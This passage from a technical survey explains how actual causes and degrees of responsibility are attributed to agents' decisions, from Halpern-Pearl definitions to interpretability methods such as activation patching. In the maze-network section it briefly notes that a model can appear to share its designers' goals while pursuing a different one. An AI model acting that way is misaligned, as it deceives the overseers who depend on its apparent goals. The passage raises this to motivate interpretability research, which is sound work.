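The actual values were 1 for Red, Blue and RedIn, and 0 for BlueIn. Under the modified version, the analyst holds BlueIn at 0 and changes Red to 0. This clears the aisle, so the red robot's decision is a cause. Changing Blue to 0 never clears the aisle, whichever variables the analyst holds fixed, because the red robot is still in it.

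The earlier versions give the same answer but take more steps to reach it. To count the blue robot's decision as a cause, the analyst would set Red to 0, so that the aisle is blocked only if Blue is 1. But AC2(b) requires the aisle to stay blocked even when BlueIn is held at its actual value of 0. The aisle is not blocked in that case, so the blue robot's decision is not a cause.

| Case | But-for test on single decisions | Original and updated versions | Modified version |
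|---|---|---|---|
| Joint entry | No cause | Each robot's decision | The two decisions jointly |
| Red first | No cause | The red robot's decision | The red robot's decision |

The disagreement over joint entry matters to a manager who wants to prevent the next delay. A manager who is told that the red robot's decision was a cause might reprogram only that robot and find the aisle still blocked. Describing the two decisions as a joint cause makes it clear that both have to change. The modified version also distinguishes joint entry from the case of a wider aisle that only two robots together can block. In that case, each decision passes the but-for test and is a cause by itself under every version.

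### Unrolling a decision process over time

To apply these definitions to a whole run of an agent, the analyst needs a causal model of the run. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, build one for tasks in which several agents each see only part of the situation. They "unroll" the process, giving each time step its own variables:

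- Stateₜ := g(Stateₜ₋₁, Actionsₜ₋₁, noise)
- Observationₜ := h(Stateₜ, noise)
- Informationₜ := k(Informationₜ₋₁, Actionₜ₋₁, Observationₜ, noise)
- Actionₜ := the policy's output for Informationₜ and noise

Each agent has its own version of the last three equations. An agent's information state contains whatever it bases its decision on, such as its memory of earlier observations. Every variable depends only on variables from the same or an earlier step, so the model has no loops, as the Halpern-Pearl definitions require.

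The analyst can then use the usual steps of abduction, action and prediction to work out how the run would have continued after a different action. For abduction, *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) infers the noise at each step from the observed state, action and next state. However, several models can fit the same transition probabilities but imply different counterfactuals.

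### Later actions that respond to earlier ones

Changing an early action usually changes what the agents do later, so the analyst must either let those later actions change or hold them fixed. Triantafyllou and colleagues use two examples to show that either choice can give a strange answer.

In one story, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and does so unless the water is already poisoned. The assassin poisons it at the first chance, and the victim dies. If the later action can respond, removing the first poisoning leads to a second one, and the victim still dies. The but-for cause is then a pair of actions, poisoning the water at the first chance and not poisoning it at the second, which oddly makes a failure to poison someone part of the cause of death. Holding the second action fixed gives the sensible answer that the first poisoning was the cause.

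In the other story, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water. The assassin sees this and poisons the wine instead, and the victim dies. If the analyst holds the poisoning of the wine fixed, an antidote in the wine would have saved the victim. The bodyguard's choice of the water is therefore a cause of the death under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition. But if the bodyguard had put the antidote in the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water, so the bodyguard could not have prevented the death.

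Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a definition that gives the sensible answer in both stories. It starts from a but-for cause, which is a minimal set of actions that would have to change to change the outcome, with later actions free to respond. An action in this set belongs to the actual cause only if the agent would have had the same information state in the counterfactual run. Otherwise, it is part of the contingency. In the water story, the assassin's second action is part of the contingency because the water would not have been poisoned by then. In the wine story, changing the assassin's action is enough to save the victim, so minimality excludes the bodyguard's action.

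The researchers tested how often this matters in Goofspiel, a bidding card game. In a set-up with 12 actions per game, the modified Halpern-Pearl definition included at least two actions in a cause in most games even though the agent's information state would have changed. The but-for test included at least three such actions in most games. These counts show that the definitions often disagree, but they don't establish which one is right, because the researchers designed the criterion themselves.

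*A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (2025) argues for a simpler definition of cause, in which an almost unchanged but-for test is enough if one describes the task in a sufficiently rich logic of actions.

An analyst can also report both calculations. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) studies agents that work through a series of model calls, searches and other steps. A step can have almost no direct effect on the final decision but a large total effect, because it changed what a later step chose to do. For example, scanning a shelf label may lead a robot to enter the aisle where it gets stuck. The scan has no effect on the delay if the robot's later choice is held fixed, but it causes the whole delay if that choice is allowed to respond to the scan.

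### When the outcome is the agent's own choice

The event to explain can also be the agent's choice of action. Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, extend the framework from their 2022 paper, *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, and apply the original and updated Halpern-Pearl definitions to events of the form "the policy selects this action in this state". They state that their framework cannot explain why an action with random outcomes led to a particular outcome, so it can explain why the robot chose Short but not why a collision occurred.

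The framework uses two causal models. One keeps the policy fixed and varies the features of the state. The other represents the calculation by which a planner arrives at its policy:

V(s) = max over a of Σ T(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

V(s) is the value of state s, T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and R is the reward. In this model, changing a reward or a probability changes the values and possibly the choice. The two models together give four types of explanation, shown here for the robot that went Long at the junction:

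| Type | What varies | Answer at the junction |
|---|---|---|
| State features | The situation, with the policy fixed | The worker was in the short corridor |
| Rewards | What the agent gains or loses | A collision costs 20; if it cost less than 8, Short would be better |
| Transitions | The chances of each result | Short has a 0.5 chance of a collision; below 0.2, Short would be better |
| Values | The worth of future states | Long leads to a delivery without a collision |

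Only explanations based on state features are practical for a neural network policy, because an analyst can't read the rewards and transition probabilities from the network and vary them.

The exact method has four steps:

1. Build a causal graph of the calculation.
2. Arrange the graph in layers, so that each variable affects only the next layer.
3. Remove variables that cannot influence the choice.
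4. Work backwards from the choice, finding the causes in the nearest layer, then the causes of those causes, and so on.

A final pass discards any set of variables that contains a smaller cause. Nashed and colleagues prove that the layered graph preserves the causal relationships for tasks with a fixed number of steps, although continuous quantities such as rewards must be rounded to a limited number of values. For tasks without a fixed end, the program leaves out everything beyond a chosen number of steps and deletes links that would create loops, so the result is approximate.

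Explanations based on values use a separate, faster approximation called beam search. It looks ahead one step at a time and keeps only the few future states that contribute most to the current state's value. A state's contribution is its value multiplied by the chance of reaching it.

Nashed and colleagues tried all four types on a robot that crosses a grid towards one of several goals and can stop for repairs. In one scenario, the robot lost 1 point for each repair, and the rewards at goals 1 and 3 were both causes of its turn to the left. When it gained 2 points for each repair instead, the reward at goal 1 was no longer a cause, because the robot would keep returning for repairs and never reach that goal. A designer who saw this could tell that the reward for repairs was a mistake.

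### Scoring the causes with Mean RESP

The researchers' main algorithm, Mean RESP, tests sets of variables directly and gives each a score, which they call responsibility. To score a set X, the program does the following:

1. Choose a number β of other variables to change, starting with 0.
2. For each way of changing β other variables, check that neither the full change nor any part of it alters the action while X keeps its actual value. Otherwise, skip it.
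3. Give X every other possible value in turn, and count how often the action changes. Divide by the number of values X can take.
4. Add up the results, then divide by the number of combinations tried and by 1 + β.
5. If the score is 0, increase β by 1 and repeat. Otherwise, stop.

Step 2 corresponds to the updated AC2(b), and step 3 to AC2(a). A cause scores lower if it matters only after many other changes.

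At the junction with the worker present and the light on, the three policies that would produce identical logs get different scores:

| Policy | Score for Worker | Score for Light |
|---|---|---|
| Long if the light is on | 0 | 0.5 |
| Long if the worker is there | 0.5 | 0 |
| Long if either is true | 0.125 | 0.125 |

If the policy relies on the light, one of Light's two values changes the action, which gives 1/2. Under the "either" policy, the program must remove the worker before the light makes a difference. This works for one of Worker's two values, so the score is (1/2) / (2 × 2) = 0.125.

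The "either" policy is overdetermined, like joint entry, and Mean RESP counts each feature as a cause by itself. Nashed and colleagues did not include the modified definition, under which the two features would form a joint cause.

The researchers also compared the original and updated definitions with Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides credit for a result among the inputs. They used 60 states from each of four tasks, including Taxi and Lunar Lander. On average, the lists of most important features differed by about 10–20% between methods. An explanation that mentions only one or two features could therefore change with the definition.

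### Two studies of simulated driving

About 200 people took part in each of two online studies. In the first, participants watched three clips of a simulated car and, for each clip, ranked seven explanations by how well they would help someone understand the car's behaviour. Four explanations came from the new framework, one of each type. The other three came from older heuristic methods, which use state features, rewards or transitions without formal causal analysis.

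People preferred the causal version for each of these three kinds of information (p < 0.0001 for each). They also preferred explanations based on state features to those based on rewards or transitions, and they ranked the heuristic explanation based on state features no lower than the causal explanations based on rewards and transitions.

In one example, the heuristic explanation was that the car moved right because it was in the left lane. The causal explanation added that the car was 2 seconds from a collision in that lane and that the right lane was empty. The causal explanation is clearly better, but it also gives three reasons instead of one, so people may have preferred it partly because it gave them more information. The study measured which explanations people thought would help, not whether they could then predict what the car would do.

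In the second study, one group imagined being passengers and the other imagined being drivers who could take control. Participants rated how each explanation affected their trust and understanding, and whether it was necessary. The two groups' ratings differed significantly only for explanations from future states (p = 0.005). The most common response to all the questions was "somewhat agree". Nashed and colleagues acknowledge that self-reported trust is a weak measure and that the simulation was not very realistic.

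### Verdicts that depend on the chosen variables

An obvious objection to the Halpern-Pearl approach is that the person who builds the model can change the answer. In the red-first case, for example, leaving out the variables RedIn and BlueIn would make the model identical to the one for joint entry, and the blue robot's decision would also be a cause.

Adding variables can also change the answer for joint entry. Suppose the model has separate variables for whether the aisle contains only the red robot, only the blue robot or both. It contains both, so "only blue" is 0. Under the modified definition, the analyst can now hold "only blue" at 0 and remove the red robot. The aisle is then clear in the model, so the red robot's decision becomes a cause by itself, although nothing about the event has changed. The answer also depends on which values a variable can take. In one of Halpern's examples,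 company A dumps 100 kg of pollutant in a river, company B dumps 60 kg, and 80 kg is enough to kill the fish. Under the earlier versions, B is a cause if A could have dumped, say, 50 kg, but not if A could only have dumped 100 kg or nothing.

Halpern and Pearl reply that this dependence is "a feature of our model, not a bug", because it directs the argument to which model best represents the situation, which is what lawyers argue about. Halpern similarly defends the change in the joint-entry verdict. Someone who includes a variable for how the aisle came to be blocked evidently cares about how, and without the red robot it would have been blocked differently.

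Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, shows that adding variables to a model one after another can switch an event between cause and non-cause infinitely often, even if each new variable preserves all the relationships in the old model. He limits this with normality, which he introduced in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008). The analyst ranks situations by how normal they are, and may use a contingency only if the resulting situation is at least as normal as what really happened. Under this rule, a new variable can turn a cause into a non-cause, but further variables can't make it a cause again.

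Using normality to exclude worlds can leave an outcome with no cause. Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that, in the wine story, a world in which the assassin poisons the drink that contains the antidote is less normal than one in which he does not. If that world is excluded, not even the poisoning counts as a cause of the victim's death. The modeller also has to choose how to rank worlds by normality. In *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011), Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock stress the need to justify the chosen model and to state principles for what makes a model reasonable.

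The reply is convincing for a court, where each side can challenge the other's model, but a passenger who gets a one-sentence explanation from a self-driving car cannot challenge the model behind it. The variables used in an automatic explanation therefore need to be available to someone who can question them, such as an engineer investigating an accident.

### The cost of an exact search

The other main objection is that finding actual causes takes too long. To test one decision under the modified definition, a simple program tries every set of other variables it could hold fixed. With 40 other variables, there are 2⁴⁰ sets, or about a trillion. Halpern proves that testing whether a single event is a cause is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every case as the number of variables grows. Testing causes under the updated definition is even harder.

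Mean RESP has the same problem. Its worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of variables, and in tests on Lunar Lander, the exact version slowed down sharply as the researchers added features or possible values.

To fix this, they test random samples of variables and values instead of all of them. The running time depends mainly on how many samples the user requests and how many variables the program may change at once. The sampled version stayed fast in the Lunar Lander tests. It never reports a false cause, because it gives a positive score only after finding a change that meets the definition. It can miss real causes, but the expected rate of misses after n samples is at most (1 − ρ)ⁿ, where ρ is the true score. For a cause with a score of 0.1, 50 samples reduce this limit to about 0.5%. For one with a score of 0.001, the limit is still 95%, so a variable's absence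 from the list is weak evidence that it had no influence.

Other researchers make the search more efficient. *Searching for Actual Causes* proposes approximate algorithms whose precision the user can adjust. *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (2025) turns the search into logical constraints for an automatic solver and speeds it up by using and refining simplified models. This method found probabilistic causes of safety violations in Mountain Car, Lunar Lander and a simulated F-16 autopilot. The paper leaves Markov decision processes, which also leave open which action the agent takes, to future work.

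## Dividing responsibility among several agents

When several agents contribute to an outcome, a list of actual causes doesn't show how much each one mattered. Chockler and Halpern illustrate this with an election in *Responsibility and Blame*. Under the original Halpern-Pearl definition, each winning vote is a cause of the victory whether the result is 11–0 or 6–5, although a single vote seems to have mattered far more in the 6–5 election.

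### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern define a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause alone. Anything that isn't a cause has degree 0.

- In the 6–5 election, any one of the six could have reversed the result by switching. No other vote has to change first, so k = 0 and each has degree 1.
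- In the 11–0 election, five other voters must switch before any single vote becomes decisive, so k = 5 and each voter has degree 1/6.

When the red and blue robots enter the aisle together, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because its decision makes a difference only if the other stays out. When the red robot enters first, the blue one has degree 0, but the red robot's degree depends on which contingencies the analyst allows. If the analyst may hold the blue robot outside, where it actually was, nothing else has to change and the red robot has degree 1. But the blue robot would then head for an empty aisle and stop at the entrance for no reason. An analyst who rules this out as unreasonable must change the blue robot's decision first, which lowers the red robot's degree to 1/2.

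These degrees add up to 6 in the close election and to 11/6 in the landslide, so they are not shares of a fixed total. They measure how close each voter came to being decisive. This helps engineers find weak points, because a component with degree 1 is critical by itself, while a degree of 1/3 means the system can survive two simultaneous failures. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, adds that the measure agrees qualitatively with how people allocate responsibility.

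### Teams that act over many steps

Unlike a voter, who acts once, a robot acts many times and often sees only part of the warehouse. Triantafyllou and colleagues developed for such teams the definition of actual cause that handles the assassin and bodyguard examples. It requires the agent's information to stay the same, a condition they call "counterfactual eligibility". It also requires that no smaller combination of cause and contingency qualify, whereas the Halpern-Pearl definitions require only the cause itself to be minimal.

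To score an agent rather than a single event, they start from a version of Chockler and Halpern's measure. For each cause, they divide the number of the agent's actions in the cause by the total number of actions in the cause and its contingency. The agent's degree of responsibility is the highest of these ratios.

An agent can manipulate this score by being prepared to repeat a harmful action. Suppose the assassin poisons the water at the first chance and would not have tried again. The first poisoning is the whole cause, and the assassin has degree 1. If the assassin would have used the second chance after failing at the first, the contingency contains one more action and the degree drops to 1/2. Triantafyllou and colleagues prevent this by not counting the agent's own actions in the contingency, which gives the assassin degree 1 in both cases.

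They also object that the highest result reflects only one cause, even though taking part in many causes is evidence of power over the outcome. They therefore use a weighted average over all the causes. The difference is large in one of their examples from Goofspiel, a bidding card game, in which two agents drew 0–0 against two opponents. The researchers list 19 causes, each a minimal set of changes with which the agents would have won. The first agent could have won the game just by opening with a different card. The second agent always needed at least one further change, but it takes part in 17 of the 19 causes, compared with 11 for the first.

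| Measure | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Highest result | 1 | 0.50 |
| Average with equal weights | 0.32 | 0.61 |

The average also has a weakness, because it counts variants such as opening with a 1 and opening with a 2 separately, so an agent's score can change if the modeller divides its options more finely. The researchers also propose weightings that merge some of these variants.

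Their simulations of 250 Goofspiel games also tested the minimality requirement. With 12 actions per game, the modified Halpern-Pearl definition produced at least 13 causes in most games, at least 4 of which violated minimality. Correcting for violations of eligibility and minimality changed the agents' degrees of responsibility, summed over both agents, by a maximum of 0.5 to 1.12, depending on the formula. These are the largest changes in any game and don't show the typical change. Chockler and Halpern's highest-result measure was the most sensitive to violations of eligibility, but violations of minimality affected it in only 1 of the 250 games.

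### Searching within a budget

The researchers found these causes by trying every combination of changed actions, which quickly becomes impractical. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) instead uses a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which mostly searches the branches that have scored well so far but still samples the others.

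Their program, RA-MCTS, builds up a set of changes in stages:

1. Choose a time step, an agent and an action other than the one the agent would take there, given the changes already made.
2. Either stop or add another change at a later step.
3. After stopping, replay the game with the changes. If the outcome differs, record the set as a candidate cause and compute each agent's degree of responsibility from it.
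4. Pass these scores back up the branch to guide later choices. The search concentrates on one agent at a time, in rotation, and also uses information such as how close the losing team came to winning.

The program discards any branch that could only add unnecessary changes to a set that already works. If it later finds an explored branch unnecessary, it also removes that branch's scores so they no longer guide the search toward it.

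Triantafyllou and Radanovic tested the program on lost games of Goofspiel, Euchre and Spades. With ten cards per player, it found the exact degrees of responsibility within 420,000 simulated steps in Euchre and 350,000 in Spades. An exhaustive search of a single game could take over 10 billion steps in Euchre and 6.2 billion in Spades.

That comparison somewhat overstates RA-MCTS's advantage. An exhaustive search has to finish before it can rule out a better answer, while RA-MCTS was timed only until it reached the right one. The researchers could tell when that happened because they had already computed the answers, but in ordinary use there may be no sign of it. A closer comparison is with a brute-force search of the same tree, also timed until it first reaches the right answer. RA-MCTS needed almost five times fewer steps than that search in one set-up and at least 30% fewer in several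 others.

All these results depend on the analyst knowing the noise, such as the random choices behind the opponents' play. When the program had to infer the noise, the researchers averaged the results over ten plausible values of it. In the largest games they tested this way, the estimates came within 0.25 of the correct degrees of responsibility in more than 75% of runs. More computing would not remove the remaining error, because the record of a game often doesn't contain enough information to recover the noise.

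### Effects that pass through other agents

Even a correct degree of responsibility does not show how an action had its effect. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) studies a simulated hospital where an AI system recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis and a clinician can override them. If a different recommendation would have saved the patient, the reason may be that the recommended treatment was better, or that the clinician would have overridden it.

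To isolate the part that passes through the clinician, the researchers compare three runs with the same noise:

1. In the alternative run, the AI makes the other recommendation and everyone responds to it.
2. The actual run stays as it was.
3. In the mixed run, the AI's recommendations all stay as they were, but the clinician takes the actions from the alternative run.

The clinician-specific effect is the difference in outcome between the mixed run and the actual run. Older methods trace an effect along chosen links in the causal graph and compare only two runs. One such method always gives zero for a clinician who looks only at the patient's condition, even if a different recommendation would have changed that condition and therefore the clinician's later decisions. A modified version avoids this but can give a positive effect for a clinician who never overrides the AI.

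The effects through the clinician were often large. Among alternative AI recommendations that would have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8, close to 40% had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75 when the clinician's trust in the AI was set to 0.6. Treating such a recommendation simply as a medical mistake would overlook the clinician's part in its effect.

Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, divide the whole effect of an action. In one failed treatment, the clinician accepted the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation at step 10. Had the clinician given vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, the treatment would have succeeded with probability 0.82. The calculation has two stages:

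- Keep the ventilation, but replace all later decisions with those that would have followed the vasopressors. The chance of success is 0.374, which is the part of the effect that passes through the two decision-makers.
- Then change the treatment at step 10 as well. The chance of success rises to 0.82, so the part that passes through the patient's condition is 0.446.

The first part still has to be split between the clinician and the AI. Their separate effects don't generally add up to their joint effect, and in the experiments the discrepancy reached 95%. The researchers therefore use the Shapley value, changing the agents' responses one at a time in every possible order and averaging each agent's contribution. With two agents, the AI's share is the average of its effect when its responses change first and its additional effect when they change after the clinician's.

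| Route of the effect | Contribution | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's later recommendations | 0.217 | 26.5% |
| The clinician's later decisions | 0.157 | 19.1% |
| The patient's condition | 0.446 | 54.4% |

The division between people and patient depends on the order of the two stages. Changing the treatment first and the later decisions second could divide the same total of 0.82 differently, because a treatment may help only in combination with the decisions that follow it.

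In a second experiment, a language model instructed two agents that deliver objects on a grid. When the researchers forced one agent to pick up a green object instead of a pink one, the language model then sent that agent to the green delivery point. Yet the language model's share of the effect through agents was zero, and the agent carrying the object received all of it. The language model cannot move anything itself, so changing its instructions has no effect while the carrier's actions stay fixed. An engineer would therefore learn little from these shares about whether the planning was good.

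### Shares that add up

Shapley values always add up to the total being divided. In the elections, each of the six decisive voters gets 1/6 and each of the eleven landslide voters gets 1/11, whereas Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility are 1 and 1/6, respectively. Shapley values are suited to dividing a bill for damages, while the degrees help establish whether one agent could have prevented the damage.

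*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) examines several rules for dividing the gap between a team's average reward and the best it could achieve. The Shapley value is the only rule that distributes the whole gap, treats equal contributors equally, and makes each agent's share depend only on its contribution and rise with it. However, it can assign an agent more blame for a policy that improves the team's performance.

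In a simple example, a heavy parcel is worth 10 but needs two robots, while a light one is worth 1 and needs only the red robot. If the blue robot stands idle, the team earns 0 when the red robot waits by the heavy parcel and 1 when it delivers the light one.

| Red robot's policy | Team's reward | Gap | Red's Shapley share | Blue's Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait by the heavy parcel | 0 | 10 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
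| Deliver the light parcel | 1 | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The red robot's share of responsibility rises from 0.5 to 4.5 when it does something useful. This makes some sense because the blue robot could no longer fix the situation alone. But a designer who used these shares as penalties would teach robots to wait for partners that never arrive.

A simpler rule blames each agent for the improvement it could have made if the others had acted as before. This never penalises better performance, but when the red robot delivers the light parcel, neither robot can improve the result alone, so neither is blamed for the missing 9. When the red robot waits, the rule assigns 1 to it and 10 to the blue robot, a total that exceeds the gap. The researchers propose another rule that deliberately assigns too little blame in total to avoid such problems. They also require that an agent never receive extra blame merely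 because the analyst is unsure of its policy.

### What the agent knew and intended

None of these calculations includes what the agents knew, even where the researchers call the result "blame". Chockler and Halpern distinguish blame from responsibility by defining an agent's degree of blame as its expected degree of responsibility, given its beliefs before it acted. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle holds a live bullet, and the marksmen don't know which. The marksman with that rifle has degree of responsibility 1 and the others 0, but if each thinks the bullet is equally likely to be in any of the ten rifles, each has degree of blame 1/10.

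Blame may depend on what the agent should have believed. A doctor who prescribes a fatal drug without knowing its side effects is blameless given their own beliefs, but a court may ask what a doctor who had read the warnings would have believed. In the sepsis case, Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that a clinician who has never worked with this version of the AI cannot be expected to predict its reactions. The clinician would then bear 73.5% of the blame, which excludes the 26.5% of the effect that passes through the AI.

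Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, also consider what it would have cost to act differently. They define the blameworthiness of action a, compared with an alternative a′, as

δ × [N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)] / N

where δ is how much more likely a made the bad outcome, according to the chosen beliefs, or 0 if it made it no more likely. The cost of an action is c, and N sets how little weight costs receive. An agent's blameworthiness is the highest value over all the alternatives.

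Suppose the warehouse robot takes the short corridor past the worker and collides. Choosing Short raised the probability of a collision by δ = 0.5, and Long would have taken 4 more steps. The robot's blameworthiness is 0.5 × 16/20 = 0.4 with N = 20, and 0.25 with N = 8. If its camera missed the worker, δ may be 0 according to its own beliefs. But the warning light was on, so an investigator could argue that the robot should have known about the worker.

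If blame depends on what each agent believed, a group can cause harm for which no member is much to blame. In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) describe 100 fishermen whose lake will lose all its fish if at least 10 of them overfish. Each expects at least 10 others to do so, and all 100 overfish. Since nobody believed that their own restraint would help, each has almost no blameworthiness. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore assess the group first, by comparing what happened with what the fishermen could have achieved through coordination, and how difficult that would have been. The group's blameworthiness is high if an agreement would have been easy and low if they had no common language. The Shapley value then divides it among the fishermen. The definition covers only one action per agent, so it doesn't yet apply to a team that acts over many steps.

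Intention requires a separate test. Roughly, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner hold that an agent intends to affect an outcome if it would have had no reason to prefer its action had the outcome been fixed whatever it did. The robot earns 4 by going Long past the occupied corridor. If a collision were impossible, Short would earn 8 and the robot would switch, so it went Long to avoid a collision. If the trip were certain to take six steps on either route, Short would earn −6 on average and the robot would still go Long, so the extra steps were a side effect.

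This calculation assumes that the robot believes the true probabilities, values exactly what its designers rewarded, and chooses whatever has the highest expected value. A planner with an explicit model of the task may nearly meet these conditions, but a neural network trained by trial and error may not.

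## Explaining an action by intervening on the agent's internal activations

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test of intention assumes that an agent chooses in a certain way, and whether a trained network does so depends on its internal computations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for the cause of a choice in those computations by measuring the network's activations and changing them while it runs.

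### The case for looking inside the network

Everything in the warehouse that affects the robot's route does so through the network's activations. The worker in the corridor is a reason for the robot's choice only if something in the network responds to the worker and that response affects the output. A description of the task can therefore suggest a sensible reason that isn't the robot's. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) also want to find a model's goal inside the network for safety reasons, because a model can appear to share its designers' goals and then competently pursue a different one in new conditions.

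Intervening on activations also removes some guesswork, because a trained network is already a structural causal model in which every activation is a variable and the network's weights supply its equation. Researchers don't have to draw the causal graph by hand, and they can replay the same decision as often as necessary with one activation changed. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) treats replacing an activation as an intervention in Pearl's sense, do(activation = new value).

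Explaining an action through a network's activations is difficult because the activations have no labels. One layer of the maze network that Mini and colleagues studied contains 32,768 of them, and researchers have to work out what, if anything, each one represents.

### Reading a variable with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a variable from a network's activations. Building one takes three steps:

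1. Run the agent through many episodes, and record its activations together with the true value of the variable.
2. Train the classifier on these records. A linear probe gives each possible value k a score, w_k · g, where g is the list of activations and w_k is a list of learned weights, and predicts the value with the highest score.
3. Test the probe on new episodes, and compare it with one that receives the raw observation or the activations of an untrained network.

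The comparison shows how much of the work the agent's network has done, since a powerful enough probe could calculate the variable by itself.

Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is present in the network's activations. Suppose the warehouse robot's network has a unit W that outputs 1 when the worker is in view and a unit L that outputs 1 when the warning light is on. The network computes 6L − 3 and sends the robot Long if the result is positive. A probe could detect the worker perfectly by reading W, even though W has no influence on the route. Without W, the probe could use L instead, because the light is on exactly when the worker is there.

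### Ablation, steering and activation patching

To find out whether a network uses the information, researchers change it and observe the output.

Ablation removes information, usually by setting an activation to zero or to its average. Setting L to 0 lowers the robot's result from 3 to −3, and it goes Short past the worker, but setting W to 0 has no effect. Steering pushes an activation in a chosen direction. Adding 1 to L when the corridor is empty raises the result from −3 to 3, and the robot goes Long for no visible reason. In a large network, the experimenter adds a list of numbers, often a probe's learned weights.

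Activation patching replaces activations in one run with those from another:

1. Run the network on a "clean" input, here the worker with the light on. The result is 3.
2. Run it on a "corrupted" input, here the empty corridor with the light off. The result is −3.
3. Run the clean input again, but give one activation its value from the corrupted run and let the rest of the network compute as usual.
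4. Record how far the output has moved. Patching W leaves it at 3, and patching L moves it to −3.

Patching from the corrupted run into the clean one tests whether the clean information at that place was necessary. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) patches in the opposite direction, from the clean run into the corrupted one, to test whether the information is enough to restore the original behaviour. Patching can miss causes. For example, if either the worker or the light were enough to send the robot Long, patching one unit at a time would find no effect, because the other would still send it Long.

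When an agent acts repeatedly, changing one action also changes the situations it faces later. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore keeps an ablation in place while the agents continue playing, instead of measuring only the next output.

### Causal abstraction

Patching one activation tests a single causal link, whereas causal abstraction is a standard for testing a complete account of what a network does. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) describes causal abstraction as a general way to relate a network's computations to causal explanations that people can interpret.

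The researcher writes a small causal model, such as "Danger := Worker; Route := Long if Danger = 1, otherwise Short", and states which of the network's activations are supposed to hold each variable. For each pair of test inputs, the researcher runs the network on the first input with the "Danger" activations taken from the second, then runs the small model on the first input with Danger set to its value for the second. If the network and the small model give the same route for every pair, the small model is a valid abstraction of the network. With real networks, researchers usually report how often the two agree.

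In the example, an account that places Danger in unit W fails. If the first input is the occupied corridor and the second is the empty one, the small model predicts Short, but the robot still goes Long. An account that places Danger in L passes, but other accounts may pass too.

### A goal inside a maze network

Mini and colleagues studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that steers a mouse through mazes. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top right 5 × 5 squares. When experimenters put it elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the top right corner.

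The researchers examined 128 channels halfway through the network, each a grid of activations laid out like the maze. In 11 of them, high activations marked the position of the cheese. To test whether the agent uses these channels to locate the cheese, they replaced the channels' activations with those from other mazes, some with the cheese in the same place and some with it elsewhere. If the rest of the network uses only the cheese's location from these channels, a swap from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing. If the channels influence the agent through other features of the maze, both kinds of swap should disturb its behavior about equally.

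In 200 mazes, the researchers compared the agent's most likely action before and after the swap, at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. Swapping in activations from mazes with the cheese elsewhere changed this action in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The account is therefore roughly right but not exact, since if it were exact, swaps with the cheese in the same place would never change the action.

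The researchers then set one activation in one channel to a high value, and the agent often went to the part of the maze that corresponded to that activation. The channel therefore influences where the agent goes, rather than merely recording where the cheese is. Editing all 11 channels redirected the agent slightly more effectively, and moving the real cheese was more effective still, so the network must have other ways of locating the cheese.

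To steer the agent, Mini and colleagues computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activations in a maze without cheese from its activations in the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector from the network's activations made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A vector for the top right corner worked only when they added it.

### Future moves in a chess network

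The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone, which chooses a move in a single pass. The version they used had learned by imitating an earlier model's search results rather than from its own trial and error. They asked whether it looks ahead to future moves or only recognises promising patterns on the current board.

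The study used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker version of it does not. Each has a winning line of at least three moves, starting with Leela's move, the opponent's reply and Leela's next move. The study paired each puzzle with a corrupted position that differs by one piece or square. It used changes that strongly affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's, so that patching would target what Leela computes beyond what the weaker network does.

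Leela has a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, and the researchers patched one square in one layer at a time. If the network only matched patterns, the square where the third move will land should be no more important than most others. In layer 10, patching that square reduced the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle among 61 other squares, leaving out the altered square and the one where the first move lands, averaged only 0.55.

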